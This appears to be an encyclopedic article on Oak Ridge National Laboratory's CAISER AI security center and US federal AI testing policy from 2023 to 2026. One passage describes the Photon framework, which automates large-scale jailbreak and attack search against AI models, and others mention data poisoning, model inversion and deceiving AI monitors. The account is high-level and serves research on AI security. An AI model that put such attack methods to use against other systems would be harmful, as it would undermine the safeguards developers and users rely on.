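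In March 2026, *ORNL Develops Photon Framework to Detect AI Vulnerabilities at Scale* (Jamison, 2026) introduced Photon. ORNL researchers adapted it from DeepHyper, a program that searches for the settings that make a neural network perform best. Photon searches for the settings that make an attack most damaging. It starts with known attacks from the scientific literature and keeps refining those that work, while also looking for new weaknesses. Many copies run at once and share their results, so a success in one improves the attacks in the others. The search ends when the attacked model's performance stops getting worse.

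ORNL's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery* reports that Photon can try 60,000 jailbreak prompts an hour, which are inputs meant to make a model do things its developers have tried to prevent. Photon kept 1,920 graphics processors on the Frontier supercomputer busy more than 95% of the time. If both figures describe the same setup, each processor handled about 31 prompts an hour, or one every two minutes, and Photon's speed came from running so many processors at once.

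Photon is a good answer to two problems that the founders raised in 2024. It automates much of the work of checking published attacks, and it uses algorithms for work that others had hired people to do. ORNL estimates that human red teams could need years to match it. However, the number of prompts tried is a poor guide to the number of serious flaws found. When it introduced Photon, ORNL did not give a success rate, name the models it had tested, or say whether any developer had fixed a flaw as a result.

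Begoli was still the center's director when ORNL introduced Photon. The laboratory now usually spells out "Artificial Intelligence" in the center's name, but the acronym is still CAISER. In May 2026, ORNL still described the center as an expansion of the AI Initiative.

More has changed around the center. Shaun Gleason, who directed the Cyber Resilience and Intelligence Division in March 2023, moved to a laboratory initiative on science and security, and ORNL's *Mason Rice* lists Rice, a retired Army officer, as the division's director. By June 2026 ORNL had also advertised for a leader of a Secure Artificial Intelligence Research group in the division. The group's work, making AI systems more secure and managing their risks, overlaps heavily with the center's, but the advertisement did not mention CAISER or how the two would divide the work.

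## How the founding fit federal AI policy

While ORNL was forming the center in 2023, several other parts of the federal government were working out how to test AI. There is no evidence that any of them asked ORNL to create it. ORNL later linked the center to White House policy, after President Biden signed an order that addressed some of the same issues.

### Policy before the launch

In January 2023, around the time Begoli began putting the center together, NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to reducing harms from AI systems. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), a fact sheet from 4 May, lists the framework alongside the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a February order that told agencies to root out bias in their technology. The blueprint and the order dealt mainly with people's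 rights rather than attackers.

The White House's requests to companies focused more on security. Seven companies made voluntary commitments in July. Eight more, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined on 12 September, about two weeks before ORNL's announcement. According to Bloomberg Law's *Apple to Adopt Voluntary AI Safeguards Established by Biden* (2024), the companies promised to test their systems for discriminatory tendencies, security flaws and national security risks, and to share the results. PYMNTS's *Apple Signs Biden Administration’s Commitment for AI Safety* adds that many of the companies already followed many of these practices. The companies were still responsible for the testing, so Begoli's case for a tester with no product to sell still applied.

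The Department of Energy was also concerned with AI security. Its 2023 report *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* was largely about what AI could do for science. But according to *Innovation, Safety, and Security* (2023), a post on the department's website, the report also identified a pressing need for "scientific grounding in areas such as bias, transparency, security, and validation". CAISER fits that need well, although ORNL did not cite the report when it launched the center.

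ORNL was making a similar case in Washington before the launch. That summer Balaprakash, ORNL's director of AI programs, spoke at a roundtable held by the White House science office and the National Science Foundation, part of a series meant to inform a strategic plan for AI research. ORNL's *AI director featured at White House roundtable, Capitol Hill briefings* reports that he called for guardrails to keep models from being corrupted and for ways to check a model's decisions throughout its life. The roundtable was about academic research, so it is weak evidence that ORNL influenced the order that followed.

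### The National Security Agency's center

On 28 September 2023, one day after the date on outside copies of ORNL's announcement, the National Security Agency (NSA) announced its own AI Security Center. The NSA gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. Its director, General Paul Nakasone, defined AI security as "protecting AI systems from learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing" (Clark, 2023, *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*). Learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing correspond to data poisoning, adversarial examples and model inversion, three of the threats that worried ORNL.

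But the two centers had different jobs. The NSA's center was to promote the secure use of AI in national security systems and among defense contractors, mainly by developing best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks. It could also draw on foreign intelligence, as MeriTalk's *NSA Launching New AI Security Center* reports, so it might learn which attacks an adversary was preparing. ORNL's center was to do basic research as well as testing, and to inform the public.

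Their subjects also differed slightly. Nakasone wanted to stop foreign actors from stealing American AI, a problem ORNL did not mention when it launched CAISER. ORNL included deepfakes, which fall outside Nakasone's definition unless someone has tampered with the system that makes them.

Nakasone expected to work with the national laboratories, but he did not single out ORNL in the remarks Clark reported, and ORNL did not name the NSA as a partner. The close timing looks like a coincidence. The NSA was already consolidating several existing activities on protecting AI, which is further evidence against Begoli's claim that nobody was looking systematically at how to protect it.

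### What the order asked of the Department of Energy

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.1(b) gave the secretary of energy 270 days to develop a plan for AI model evaluation tools and testbeds, which are facilities for rigorous, repeatable tests. The secretary had to carry out the plan only as far as the law and available funds allowed, and had to use existing solutions where possible. Because the order came with no new money, these terms favored laboratories that already had the computers and staff.

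At a minimum, the department had to develop tools to evaluate whether AI could generate outputs that might pose nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats. The tools also had to work on the more capable systems that developers were likely to build soon. The department had to develop guardrails to reduce these risks as well.

The center mainly asked a different question. Nuclear nonproliferation, for example, was on both lists. Under the order, a tester would ask whether a chatbot could help someone build a nuclear weapon, while the center's researchers would ask whether a country hiding a weapons program could deceive the AI that monitors use to look for it. The chatbot may be working as its user wants, but the monitoring system has failed because somebody attacked it. A poisoned malware filter would pass the order's minimum test, since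 it only labels files and cannot give advice about weapons.

The two questions overlap when a model's safety depends on its guardrails. If a developer trains a chatbot to refuse questions about weapons, finding out whether a determined user can get around the refusal requires the adversarial testing that CAISER was set up to do. Biden's order allowed for that possibility by counting a sufficiently dangerous model as a "dual-use foundation model" even if the developer had added safeguards against misuse. The overlap has grown since 2023, because the center's Photon tool now tests jailbreak prompts in large numbers.

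Other parts of the order dealt more directly with the center's question. Section 4.3 required the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, including the Department of Energy, to assess within 90 days, and at least once a year after that, how using AI might make that infrastructure more vulnerable to failures and attacks. Section 4.1(a) had NIST work with the department and others on red-teaming guidelines and test environments for AI. The order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities," which covers both dangerous outputs and weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

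CAISER's remit matched the order as a whole better than it matched the minimum requirement in section 4.1(b). Two of the center's four starting domains, biometrics and geospatial intelligence, are not in that requirement. The requirement also includes biological and chemical threats, which are not among the center's domains.

### Whether the center helped carry out the order

Begoli told the Defense Writers Group that he thought work on the order had begun in the summer of 2023, and that ORNL had started on the center "a little bit earlier", "so it was fortunate that it all happened at the same time". If he remembered correctly, the founders did not start the center in response to the order, although ORNL may have known by September that one was coming.

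On 31 October, the Department of Energy described its new duties in a post that did not mention CAISER, which ORNL had announced only about five weeks earlier. The department said it would keep ORNL's Summit supercomputer running through October 2024 to support the order, partly for a pilot program that gives researchers access to computing. Under the heading of trustworthy AI, where CAISER would also have fit, it described CITADEL, which lets researchers process health records and other protected data on ORNL's supercomputers.

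FedScoop's *How one national lab is getting its supercomputers ready*, which followed a visit to Oak Ridge soon after the order, also focused mostly on the supercomputers. FedScoop reported that demand for such machines exceeded supply and that ORNL accepted only a fraction of proposed projects. A security center that needed a lot of time on Frontier would therefore compete with researchers in many other fields.

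Before the end of 2023, ORNL published an article headlined as support for the order. The laboratory wrote that Biden's aims fit well with its AI Initiative and presented CAISER as part of what it could offer, but it did not say the order had given the center an assignment. Begoli called the center "one of the earliest research organizations" to study these topics scientifically, which is easier to defend than ORNL's earlier claim to be launching the field.

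In April 2024 a reporter asked Begoli what role the center was playing under the order. He said the laboratory was "supporting other agencies with expertise", particularly in experimental evaluation and testing, and that the center wanted to advance the science of AI security, but he did not name a specific task.

The 270 days ended on 26 July 2024. That day, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* reported that the department had developed and expanded its testbeds and evaluation tools. FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments* noted that some details of agencies' completed work were not immediately public.

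The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* describes AI testbeds at seven national laboratories, where staff tried out new chips and computer designs and red-teamed AI models for several agencies. Its account of the red-teaming does not mention CAISER. By October the department had used its tools to test the risk that models posed to nuclear security, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024).

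The clearest link between ORNL and the government's testing of advanced models came in November 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST, set up a task force to test such models for national security risks. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists ORNL among the ten department laboratories that joined. Members were to develop new tests and carry out red-teaming exercises together, which is work the center could do. But the announcement does not mention the center, and it attributes the task force to a national security memorandum rather than Executive Order 14110.

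The center has no publicly documented task under the order. This is only weak evidence that it played no part, since White House summaries rarely name a unit inside a laboratory and some of the nuclear testing was probably secret. Begoli's staff may well have given advice. But ORNL's claim to support the order is based only on its relevant expertise and Begoli's general description.

### After the order

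A testing program based on an executive order is vulnerable because the next president can revoke the order. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 bill, cited section 4.1(b) of President Biden's order as giving the secretary of energy the lead in developing testbeds and assessing AI applications. The bill did not become law, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Trump's order of 23 January, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, directed officials to review agency actions under Biden's order and suspend or rescind those that conflicted with the new policy. In a plan reprinted as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration later complained that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

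There is no documented effect on CAISER, which predated the order and continued after its revocation. Much of the testing that section 4.1(b) called for also continued. The Department of Energy's current page *What is Super Intelligence?* describes work on adversarial testing against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and cyber threats to the power grid.

By October 2024 the AI Safety Institute had begun testing major new models before their release, under agreements with two leading developers. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the House Science Committee (2026), Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government for AI testing and research, and assigned it unclassified evaluations of national security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.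 ORNL has classified computers, so it may still have a role in classified testing, but there is no record that the restructuring brought CAISER any work or took any away.

The Genesis Mission matters more to ORNL as a whole. Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI* (2025) describes a platform that will join the national laboratories' supercomputers and data. One of the mission's challenges involves the records that first made Begoli worry about AI security. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* reports that copies of veterans' clinical and genetic data remain in a secure enclave at ORNL, and that researchers have used Frontier to train models on 1.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of clinical text. Such models make the center's research more relevant, although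 there is no clear evidence that CAISER has received money or a task from the mission.

At least one related project went to a different laboratory. In April 2026 the Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California launched Mjölnir, a testbed that lets energy companies upload their AI models and attack them. The department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) presents it as part of the Genesis Mission. Users can measure how easily an attacker could manipulate a model or extract private data from it, and can compare models. This work is very close to CAISER's purpose. The department's Stormbreaker tool measures how well a model could help someone defend or attack critical infrastructure, which is closer to the question in section 4.1(b).

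ORNL has called CAISER "the nation's premier research center" for finding and reducing risks in AI systems. That claim is hard to assess because Livermore, CAISI and the NSA do overlapping work. The Department of Energy has not made Oak Ridge its only site for AI security work.

The NSA's role has also grown. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which sets up a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, the NSA and two other agencies are to create a secret benchmark that the NSA will use to decide which new models count as frontier models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. CAISER has no documented role in the framework.

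On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "superintelligence" and "SI". Existing legal definitions stayed the same for the time being, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*. The new term is confusing because "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the Department of Energy now applies it to any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions. Biden's order defined AI in almost the same way.

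Giella (2026) reported in December that agencies have adopted the term unevenly (*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). NIST used "SI" in its November draft on adversarial machine learning, and the NSA's center is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, though Nakasone's definition of AI security is otherwise unchanged. There is no record of a similar change to CAISER's name.
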